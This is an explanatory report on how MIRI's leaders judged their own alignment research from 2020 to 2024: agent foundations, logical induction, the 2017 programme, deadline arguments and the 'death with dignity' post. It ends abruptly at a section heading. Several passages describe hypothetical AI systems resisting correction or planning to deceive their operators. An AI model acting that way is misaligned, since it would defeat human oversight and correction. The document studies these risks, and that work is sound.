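# MIRI leaders' pessimistic judgments of their own research, 2021 to 2023

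## What is MIRI, and what research was being judged?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Between December 2020 and January 2024 its leaders, above all its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its longtime executive director Nate Soares, said publicly that neither MIRI nor the field around it had made the progress they thought necessary. MIRI ran two main research programmes, a theoretical one called agent foundations and an engineering-heavy, mostly unpublished one that started in 2017. "We did not solve the problem in time", "the 2017 programme failed" and "the theory was worthless" are different claims, though readers often take the leaders' statements as a verdict on everything MIRI had done. Telling the claims apart requires some knowledge of what each programme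 was for.

### The institute and its people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its builders intend, so that it does not cause catastrophe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reasoned in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superhuman system with the wrong goal would therefore have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it, even if it did not hate anyone or crave power.

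Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to a history MIRI published in January 2024, he came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly tried to build communities interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. Technical research became its main focus in 2013.

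Four people recur in this report. Yudkowsky is a decision theorist and, as senior research fellow, did much to shape the research agenda. Soares, a former Google software engineer, wrote most of the agent foundations agenda and set MIRI's strategy as executive director. Malo Bourgon, who joined in 2012, ran daily operations. Rob Bensinger joined in 2013 and handles communications, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. In 2023 Bourgon became chief executive, Soares president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. MIRI announced these changes that October and said that the three disagreed about which technical research was most promising, and that the board had given each of them a separate budget to fund it.

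### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the study of how an ideal reasoner that is itself part of the world should reason, decide and trust its successors. Soares and Benya Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, argued for starting with theory, partly because of a 2002 experiment in which a search program was set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests in a simulation would never have revealed that solution. They concluded that if a far more powerful system can surprise its makers in the same way, builders need to know why the system should work, in addition to having good test results.

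Soares and Fallenstein also drew an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build that player, because the full tree is far too large, but a programmer who has the description can say what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence. They granted that engineers have often built things first and understood them later, but argued that this order is too dangerous where mistakes can cost lives.

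Much of the difficulty arises because a real agent is inside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through a screen, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her mind is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She therefore cannot use the usual Bayesian method, which starts with a large stock of complete hypotheses and eliminates those that observations contradict. The best existing theories of rational agency mostly describe agents like Alexei, but an AI in the physical world would be in Emmy's position.

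Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good, also has a problem here. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. A common method calculates each action's expected payoff given that the agent takes it. But an agent that can inspect its own program may already know that it will take the ten. Taking the five then has probability zero, so calculating its expected payoff means dividing zero by zero.

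An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice pays, takes the five if it proves that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0." If S had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five, which would make the first half of S true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that whenever a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars. Demski and Garrabrant point out that more thinking does not fix the error.

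Logical uncertainty is a more familiar condition, but it also has no standard theory. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares describes a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone might know exactly how the machine works but lack the time to deduce where the ball will land. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this person's uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every true statement of arithmetic follows from "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of that sum.

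Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust its successors. An AI that designs a smarter version of itself cannot check in advance everything the new version will do, because if it could, the new version would not be smarter. It has to argue in general terms that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor's reasoning is sound because it works the same way. But a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own reasoning sound only if it is inconsistent. MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and hoped that methods using probability instead of strict proof might get round it. The agenda also included corrigibility, which means that an AI lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them.

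MIRI renamed its existing research agenda "agent foundations" in July 2016, in an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to distinguish it from a new agenda about systems resembling present-day machine learning. MIRI (2016) planned to give the new agenda about half its research effort. That agenda shrank in 2017, when its researchers moved on to other projects. It was separate from the engineering programme that began the same year.

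### Logical induction, an example of a result

The best-known product of agent foundations is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities over time. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50%. Such an algorithm counts as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits against its prices with a strategy that a computer can calculate in polynomial time (that is, reasonably efficiently).

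For example, suppose nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of π, and the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in statements of the form "this digit is a 7". A trader could sell a share for digit after digit. About one in ten would cost the trader a dollar, leaving an average gain of 20 cents a share, so the total profit would grow without limit. The criterion rules out unlimited profit of this kind, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other properties from this one requirement that earlier writers had wanted in a good reasoner, including well-calibrated probabilities and a form of trust in one's own future beliefs that avoids the paradoxes of self-reference.

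*Logical Induction* says that its algorithm wastes computing resources, does not decide what is worth thinking about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. It calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". MIRI (2017) nonetheless described the result as its biggest research news of the year in its annual review. Soares later explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI was excited because it could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier nobody there could write down any. He said that machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction and that it was never meant for them to use.

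Soares called this kind of advance "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. The goal is demanding, and outsiders have trouble judging progress toward it because a theorem can be correct without making people better able to build a safe machine.

### The 2017 programme

In spring 2017 MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites AlphaGo as part of the reason. That program had beaten the best human Go players without a large conceptual advance. The same post announced some "very preliminary and exploratory" research directions, which MIRI planned to keep private until at least late that year.

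The 2018 update gave the fullest public description of this research. Most modern AI comes from gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. The resulting systems work, but nobody designed their inner workings and few people can read them. MIRI wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent and alignable from the start. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made legible as thinking, and to run computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into code. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers wrote much of the software in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. MIRI began recruiting engineers, whom it could put to use far more easily than it could find the rare mathematicians suited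 to agent foundations. Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019.

Almost none of the technical content became public. Under MIRI's policy of non-disclosure by default, results stayed internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares argued that an insight into alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, and that it is hard to tell in advance which insights will do so. He said that researchers who worried about this had begun to avoid whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. He added that writing for outsiders took time, and that half-formed ideas were of little use to them. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback and donors being less able to tell whether the work deserved support. The policy also meant that when MIRI's leaders later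 judged this programme, outsiders had hardly any of the research to check the judgment against.

The new programme ran alongside agent foundations. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) still called an expanded agent foundations agenda "a major focus", and the 2018 update described the two as running in parallel. The programmes shared a philosophy and some people, but they tried to build different things. Soares wrote that anyone unexcited by logical inductors would probably be unexcited by the new work too, and that while pursuing the new lines he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of one of the older agenda's problems about successors.

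They were also meant to help in the same way. MIRI hoped to clear up enough confusion that future developers could see the problem properly and choose kinds of AI that people can understand and aim. It did not expect a theorem about agents to serve as a blueprint for an aligned AGI. Yudkowsky compared the situation to a world trying to reach the Moon before anyone had worked out calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Soares thought that an AGI built on principles like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major gains in the robustness of such systems. The plan required the understanding to reach developers before they built AGI, so even good theory could arrive too late to help.

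### Hopes in 2018, and progress by the end of 2019

The 2018 update was optimistic by MIRI's standards. Soares thought it "very possible" that the institute could resolve enough confusion in time. No one involved expected the new research to fail soon, and some hoped it would eventually lead to a way of tackling all the basic alignment problems, by which Soares meant the problems of getting an AGI to perform limited tasks. He conceded that the case for all this rested mostly on abstract argument, with few working demonstrations.

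MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called progress on the new directions "steady and significant", though significantly slower than MIRI would have liked. For its published work MIRI gave itself marks, from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"):

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| World-models, including logical uncertainty | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
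| Trust in successors and related problems | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Keeping an AI's parts from working against it | – | – | – | 2 |

Three of the four marks for 2018 fell below the forecasts of Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work. The table is not only a record of decline, because MIRI kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI also warned that the marks did not indicate overall progress.

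In December 2019, Soares again reported on the newer directions. He wrote in MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2019) that progress had been "slower than expected", but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He described staring at an obstacle for hours, realising that he and his colleagues had been thinking about it wrongly, and ending up less confused than the week before. Sometimes three seemingly unrelated problems turned out to need the same mathematical tool. He had expected more exciting results by then and was disappointed that he had spent so much time repairing his own frameworks, but he still expected such results "reasonably soon". The appeal included no concrete results from the private research to support these impressions. MIRI was confident enough to plan on hiring about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. A year after the appeal, MIRI (2020) announced that the 2017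 programme had largely failed.

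## What did MIRI's leaders say had failed, and why?

On 21 December 2020, Bourgon reviewed the year for MIRI and quoted Soares on the 2017 programme, the research Soares had been most excited about. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was using "failed" in a modest sense, to report how he and Yudkowsky had decided to spend their time, and he described no negative result that would have forced anyone else to make the same decision.

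He did not know whether the programme had failed because of how MIRI carried out the work, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory. What others can learn from the failure depends on the cause. If MIRI executed the project badly, another team could do better with the same ideas. If the domain is simply very hard, any team would have been slow, and the outcome is only weak evidence against these ideas in particular. A flaw in the theory would be more serious for agent foundations, because the two programmes shared a philosophy, though how serious would depend on which part was wrong.

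MIRI said that many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. They thought someone might rescue the projects by working out what had gone wrong in the approach, and a few of them stayed to try. Others left or moved to different experiments. MIRI's research leaders also remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from anyone, and they expected that whatever they tried next would not look much like the work popular elsewhere.

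Soares said he lost hope because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. He argued that the field has a deadline, so when a line of research is slow enough, its researchers do better to drop it and look for something with a real chance of putting the first AGI on alignable foundations. MIRI was milder in its newsletter, writing that it had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back.

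The same review was fairly favorable to MIRI's theoretical work. MIRI picked two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, an assumption that fails for Emmy. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be false. Demski listed a new argument that causal decision theory, which rates a choice by what it causes, leads an agent to accept bets that guarantee a loss. He called it a "large-ish" result.

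Some readers nevertheless took the December 2020 announcement as a retreat from agent foundations. One forum user started a discussion on the premise that MIRI was giving up its current approach to the subject. Bensinger replied that MIRI was cutting back the directions it had begun in 2017, not the projects linked to agent foundations. The user had meant "agent foundations" to cover any research into the foundations of agency, including the secret programme. Bensinger used the term for work on the original agenda or on the confusions that *Embedded Agency* describes. This report follows his usage, under which the announcement was not about agent foundations.

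### The September 2021 chat

Nine months later Yudkowsky gave a much broader judgment in an online chat with a group of invited guests, most of whom asked their questions anonymously. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When someone asked how he would reassign the researchers within the group's influence if he were their dictator, Yudkowsky said he did not know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could at best prepare for a miracle that his model did not foresee, which he described as trying to die with more dignity. He used the phrase again in a post the following April.

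Yudkowsky was judging humanity's position here, and he thought the main problem was technical. In his view, whoever built AGI first would have between three months and two years before the next group caught up. In that time they would have to align a system powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one, which he thought was too hard. A participant objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could in principle agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was still technical at any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible.

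He was just as gloomy about the AI safety community. He said almost everybody in it was failing to engage with the hard central problems and doing work that would predictably be useless for a superintelligent system. He blamed the incentive to choose projects that people know will succeed and produce a publishable paper, which in his view rules out real research from the start. He named a few exceptions. Yudkowsky thought Paul Christiano, a leading advocate of aligning AI built with existing methods, was trying to have real foundational ideas, but that all of them were wrong. He thought Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was on the way to something important but would get there far too late.

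Yudkowsky said only of MIRI's own work that current and former staff had come up with some useful notions "here and there". His example was Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from among the better actions available instead of always taking the one with the highest score. He also credited Stuart Armstrong, whom MIRI's 2020 review lists as a research associate, with good work on formalising the problem of shutting an AI down. This is faint praise for an institute he had founded two decades before. But he did not go through the agent foundations agenda item by item and judge it a failure; he did not mention logical induction or the work on trusting successors when he gave credit.

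One exchange shows how much the verdict depended on the time available. A participant protested that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed because the participant expected AGI to come later and alignment to be easier than he did. He said he did not think he put less value on solving small problems over decades, but he did not expect to have decades.

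### Work that came too slowly

The December 2020 announcement had concerned one project, but by 2022 MIRI's leaders were judging more of their research to have failed. Bensinger wrote in a forum comment that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research efforts had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to take up themselves or to make MIRI's focus. "Past alignment research efforts" plausibly includes agent foundations as well, and a reader who had thought logical induction and the new decision theories were still in progress was surprised to hear it.

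Bensinger replied that MIRI researchers were still working on the older programmes or closely related ones. Soares and Yudkowsky had stepped back because they thought AGI would arrive too soon for such slow-moving projects. As he understood their position, the research had produced useful results, and some of it was still producing them, but too slowly for them to think it was on the critical path to human survival. They did not know what was on that path and preferred to look for better ideas.

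Bensinger's comment is the fullest explanation anyone at MIRI gave of what the two men meant by failure, but he noted that neither had reviewed it and that he might have their views wrong. He was in a good position to know their views because he worked with both and handled MIRI's communications, and his explanation matches the reason Soares had given in his own words for abandoning the 2017 programme. The comment is still a paraphrase, and one should not quote it as the two men's own account.

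Yudkowsky's best-known admission of failure comes from a six-minute TED talk in 2023. He said that he had more or less founded the field of alignment two decades earlier, when nobody else found it rewarding enough to work on, and that he had tried to start early so that there would be less of a rush later. "I consider myself to have failed," he said. He meant that he had failed to avoid the rush, and he did not mention MIRI's research. He said that humanity was very far behind, that a six-month moratorium would not close the gap, and that he had no realistic plan. He also said that he did not think alignment was unsolvable in principle, and that he expected people could manage it with unlimited time and retries.

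### Solutions on paper

A later remark is harder to read as a complaint about speed. In a review of the long-running dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, Kosoy had sorted alignment researchers into "Prosers", who expect to make progress by experimenting on existing systems, and "Poets", who put more weight on theory and want to solve problems on paper before they turn up in practice. She counted herself a Poet, along with Yudkowsky and most of the people at MIRI and in agent foundations.

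Yudkowsky rejected the label in a comment underneath. He did not believe anyone could solve alignment by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping their good behaviour would carry over to dangerous ones. He did not think solutions on paper would work either. He wrote that guessing the answer was "still impossibly hard", even with some safe practice on weaker systems. He thought humanity should back off and increase its own intelligence before going any further.

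If he is right, a later deadline alone would not have saved the theoretical programme. Sixty years would help only if people spent some of them becoming smarter. In a note to its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI also attributed to both Soares and Yudkowsky the opinion that humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability.

The comment therefore goes further than "too slow" but stops short of "worthless". Yudkowsky denied that theory would be enough for people as they are now. When a reader asked how augmented people would solve the problem, he answered that they could do it however they liked, which another reader found coy. His answer didn't rule out their starting from logical induction. The comment is also consistent with the TED talk, where he had asked for unlimited retries as well as unlimited time. There are no retries if a theory's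 first serious test comes in a system able to kill everyone.

| Date | Speaker | What he judged | Standard | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Soares | The 2017 programme | Enough hope to remain the leaders' main work | Too slow for the deadline; underlying cause unknown |
| September 2021 | Yudkowsky | Humanity's prospects and the alignment field | Useful for a superintelligent system, and in time | Most researchers avoid the hard problems |
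| 2022 | Bensinger, on behalf of Soares and Yudkowsky | Their past alignment research | On the critical path to survival | Results came too slowly |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky | His attempt to start the field early | Avoiding a rush at the end | The field is very far behind |
| About the end of 2023 | Yudkowsky | Solving alignment on paper | Feasible at present human intelligence | Too hard to guess, even with safe practice |

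None of the five statements identifies a false theorem or a refuted idea in agent foundations.

### The deadline argument

Time matters in every row except the last. The argument from the deadline is that a research programme fails if it needs more years than remain before somebody builds AGI. The number of years it needs is the work it still has to do divided by the amount it gets done in a year. A programme that needs 50 more years will fail if AGI is 15 years away but succeed if AGI is 60 years away. The researchers would prove the same theorems in the same order either way, so nobody could tell from their papers alone whether the programme had succeeded.

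Somebody who says "we were too slow" is comparing the time the work required, *W*/*r*, with the time available, *T*. We can't tell from the remark alone whether the researchers were bad at their work, the problem was enormous, or the time was short. In December 2020, Soares mentioned the size of the problem and the shortage of time, and left open the possibility that the researchers had failed in implementation.

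He also used the comparison to make a practical decision. Dropping a programme that will probably be late makes sense if the same effort would have a better chance elsewhere. Searching for a new plan was one alternative, but according to Bensinger, by 2022 the search had turned up nothing that either man wanted to pursue. In that case, a programme with a small chance of finishing in time may still be the best research available. The MIRI staff who stayed with the older lines of research could have done so while accepting everything Soares said about the deadline.

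The most doubtful quantity is *r*. A reader of the 2024 strategy update replied that conceptual progress often comes suddenly. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and then Einstein published special relativity within a single year. Before such a breakthrough, the person responsible seems to everyone else to be doing "some weird thing over there". The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, which might be wrong.

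People remember Einstein, Newton and Darwin, but tend to forget the conceptual problems on which no breakthrough came, so it would be irresponsible to plan on a miracle year before AGI. Still, the reply weakens the extrapolation. Three years of slow progress by one small team with similar assumptions is weak evidence about what a different group might do in the next fifteen years. It is better evidence about that team, and Soares, who was on it, could see things about its prospects that outsiders could not.

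### How much time MIRI thought it had

In 2021 Soares put the probability of AGI by 2070 at around 85% in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a response to an April 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. MIRI reprinted the passage as a preface to the September chat. Soares wrote that fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or help programmers. Nearly all of those barriers had since fallen, he wrote, and the ones people still named were intangible. He knew of no project on the brink of AGI, but he would not have been all that shocked to hear of one, and he thought such news might come in twenty years, ten or two.

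Soares's 85% chance of AGI by 2070 is, on its own, a fairly loose deadline. It gives a theoretical programme due to finish in 2071 at most a 15% chance of finishing before AGI. The chance for a programme due in 2040 depends on how much of the 85% Soares placed before 2040, which the figure alone doesn't show.

MIRI's later estimates are tighter. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median expected wait was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, or until about 2032 and 2038. The majority predicted less than ten years, but one outlier of 52 years raised the mean. AI researchers in general expected to wait longer. AI Impacts, a group that surveys them, combined 1,714 answers from 2023 and forecast a 50% chance that machines would reach human level by 2047. The same survey had produced 2060 a year earlier, so the exact date is not very reliable.

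A programme that needed 15 more years in 2023 would finish in 2038. That is six years late by the median at MIRI, but more likely than not to be in time by the survey. The survey and the poll defined their targets differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how two people who fully agree about the quality of theoretical work can disagree about whether it has failed. At the end of 2024, MIRI again gave the pace of the work as its reason for pessimism, saying that it had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI 2024).

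### What AI-written mathematics changes

Three years after the poll, AI has begun to affect the pace of theoretical research as well as the deadline. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed a declaration about AI companies and their field. According to Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), the declaration states that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many areas of mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified the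 proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

Lesser results have become almost routine. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

On Soares's model, this is bad news for the deadline. He argued in 2021 that the good kind of theorem proving was already "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". Machines can now do that kind, so either AGI is very close or Soares was wrong about how much theorem proving requires. He may well have been wrong, because computers can check mathematical answers, which makes it easier to train and test a system in mathematics than in most human work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, asks whether the Riemann proof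 is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Anyone who shared Soares's view in 2021 ought to think it is, and to expect less time than they did then.

AI's effect on the pace of theory is less obvious. Much of agent foundations is mathematics, so AI that finds proofs could greatly shorten a programme that would otherwise take 50 years. Suppose that finding proofs takes up a share *p* of the researchers' time, and that AI reduces that time to nothing. The programme then takes 50 × (1 − *p*) years. If *p* is one half, it takes 25 years and still misses a 15-year deadline. If *p* is four fifths, it takes 10 years and meets the deadline, unless the same advances in AI have shortened the deadline to 5 years.

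Nobody has measured *p* for agent foundations, but what MIRI's researchers said about their work suggests that *p* was not especially high. Much of the achievement in logical induction was finding the right requirement, and the time Soares regretted losing in 2019 had gone into his frameworks, not proofs. One contributor to the forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* suspects that alignment needs people who can tolerate unresolved questions for years and keep even their key ideas provisional, and says that directing able people to the problem does not seem to work. A machine that excels at well-posed questions may have the same difficulty.

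Yudkowsky had argued about nearly the same point with Steve Omohundro, a researcher, in the 2021 chat. Omohundro pointed out that an early AI prover could already prove 56% of the theorems in one formal library, and predicted that its successors would soon prove every simple truth. He said builders could then refuse to run any AI system without a proof that its behaviour would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what theorem they would prove. He said one could prove a bound on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic without learning anything about whether the system was trying to kill people. Omohundro suggested starting with simple physical limits, such as a formal guarantee that a robot butler will not leave the house.

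Omohundro was right about the provers, and if anything too cautious. Yudkowsky's objection still holds because it was about what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis already had a formal statement, which experts had vetted, and Alpöge's code had to match it. Alignment has no agreed statements of that kind. Agent foundations was largely an attempt to find some, so the provers may have made that work more valuable without doing much to speed up its hardest part. The mathematicians Brune and van Erven (2026) describe a similar shift in their own subject in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, writing that human imagination has replaced finding proofs as the main bottleneck.

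MIRI also wanted developers to have understanding before they built AGI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no readable paper and that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within two days, Rubinstein (2026) offered a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written with the help of several AI models. It reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them outright. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) thinks that human understanding could stall while machines race ahead if academic mathematics does not adapt, although he expects that it will adapt and that AI can also deepen understanding. A safety guarantee might be acceptable even if nobody can follow its proof, provided that people understand the statement, but a result that leaves everyone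 as confused as before does not achieve deconfusion.

AI might help with the concepts as well as the proofs. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, from late 2021, discusses a suggestion by the researcher Richard Ngo that limited AI systems could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky thought that any system able to do such powerful work would be dangerous because of the work itself. He compared asking for a safely weak system to perform a world-saving task to asking for "nonwet water". Rohin Shah, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, considered this a major crux of their disagreement. He expected AI to improve gradually, so he thought it reasonably likely that systems would give useful help before they became able to cause extinction.

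The mathematics of 2026 gives some support to Shah's side. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky's example of a safe use of AI that was far too weak to save the world was giving a mathematician a hint about proving a theorem. Claude contributed much more than a hint to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with no visible harm. Yudkowsky could reply that aligning a superintelligence, unlike number theory, requires a system to understand people and plan in the physical world. That seems right for alignment as a whole, but it is less convincing for the theoretical part that MIRI took up in 2013, which is much closer to number theory than to engineering. A capable but limited machine might now be useful there.

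## What did "death with dignity" mean, and how was it received?

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment field discusses its work. The title repeated a phrase he had used in the September chat. He opened by calling it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since he thought survival was unattainable, he suggested that people help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post drew more than 500 comments.

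Yudkowsky introduced dignity with a hypothetical example in which Olah's research lets somebody at DeepMind warn managers that a system in training could be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't, rival projects are close behind, and the managers find plausible-sounding reasons to continue. Everyone still dies, but in his view with more dignity than if nobody had tried to produce a warning. He gave Christiano's proposals no chance of working in time.

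He wrote that MIRI "didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't". He was sad about the outcome but did not regret the attempt. Nobody could be sure that the real problems were too hard until somebody made a serious effort to solve them, and he thought it would have been worse to reach the end wondering whether an honest try would have been enough. He saw the alternative as picking easy problems that gave an illusion of progress. As one example of what the effort had achieved, he said some people now understood why training an AI to look friendly does not give it a friendly motive that lasts once its abilities reach far beyond its training.

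That is a plain statement that MIRI did not solve alignment. Yudkowsky did not mention agent foundations or the 2017 programme by name. He defended the attempt by what it might have found. That defence would hold even if the research had produced nothing, so we can infer little from it about how much he thought the theory was worth.

### Dignity in bits

Yudkowsky also measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the odds. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% moves the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, which adds about 1.01 bits. Raising it from 50% to 51% also adds one percentage point, but only about 0.06 bits.

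Yudkowsky counted this way because of what he called the logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds. The first raises the chance to 0.2%, which looks almost worthless, while the tenth raises it from about 34% to about 51%. Each project adds one bit, and the tenth could not have done so much without the other nine. Yudkowsky granted that enough bits would add up to survival but told readers not to set their hearts on it. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each, followed by more bad news.

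Log odds go up whenever probability goes up. If everyone agrees on the starting probability and on what each project would do to it, both measures rank projects in the same order. The rankings can differ when the starting probability is uncertain. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. Project A doubles the chance if it is 0.1% and otherwise does nothing. Project B raises the chance to 55% if it is 50% and otherwise does nothing.

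| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in bits | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Gain in probability of survival | 0.05 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points |
| Gain in bits, after averaging the starting chances | 0.004 | 0.19 |

Somebody who maximises expected bits chooses A, although B adds fifty times as much to the probability of survival. The mistake is averaging bits across scenarios, and people can avoid it by settling on one overall probability before they calculate. The last row averages the two possible starting chances to get 25.05%, and from there B also gains more bits. Yudkowsky was confident that the chance was close to zero, so the problem hardly arose for him, but it does for a reader who thinks he might be wrong.

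Yudkowsky used plain probability, not log odds, to decide how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and had partly burned himself out, when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50%, because effort changes the probability of survival most in that range. Now he was taking some time off. He used log odds to keep up morale and to compare projects when every plan seemed to leave the chance of survival at zero.

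### Convenient false assumptions

Yudkowsky wrote most of the post as questions and answers, many of them about the temptation to act as if a clever scheme will work when it will almost certainly fail. The reasoning is that everyone dies anyway if the scheme fails, so in terms of expected utility, everything of value lies in the possible worlds where it succeeds, and only those worlds are worth planning for.

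He objected that people who reason like this rarely stop at one assumption, because they treat the next unpleasant fact the same way. If the argument were ever valid, he wrote, a person could use it only once. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03%.

He also thought people should greatly lower their first estimates of success in a field that nobody can fully test in advance. A scheme that looked certain to work even to him might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that looked 40% likely would have no chance. He did not explain how he arrived at those numbers, and the second is hard to accept as a general rule, but lowering estimates is reasonable for a technology with no precedent. Finally, he objected that desperate schemes take resources from people preparing for the kind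 of unforeseen miracle he had described in the chat.

Yudkowsky rejected lying for similar reasons. If people who understood the danger deceived the public to keep it calm or to raise money, nobody would have reason to believe them when an opportunity came. In the comments, a reader argued that a strategy that broke ordinary moral rules would still be worth adopting if it improved the odds of success by one part in 100,000. Another replied that most people misjudge gains of that size and often mistake a loss for a gain. This is a good answer, but it also limits the usefulness of Yudkowsky's measure. On the flat part of the curve, a project worth one bit may raise the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody can reliably tell it from a project that does the same amount of harm.

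### Which parts were jokes

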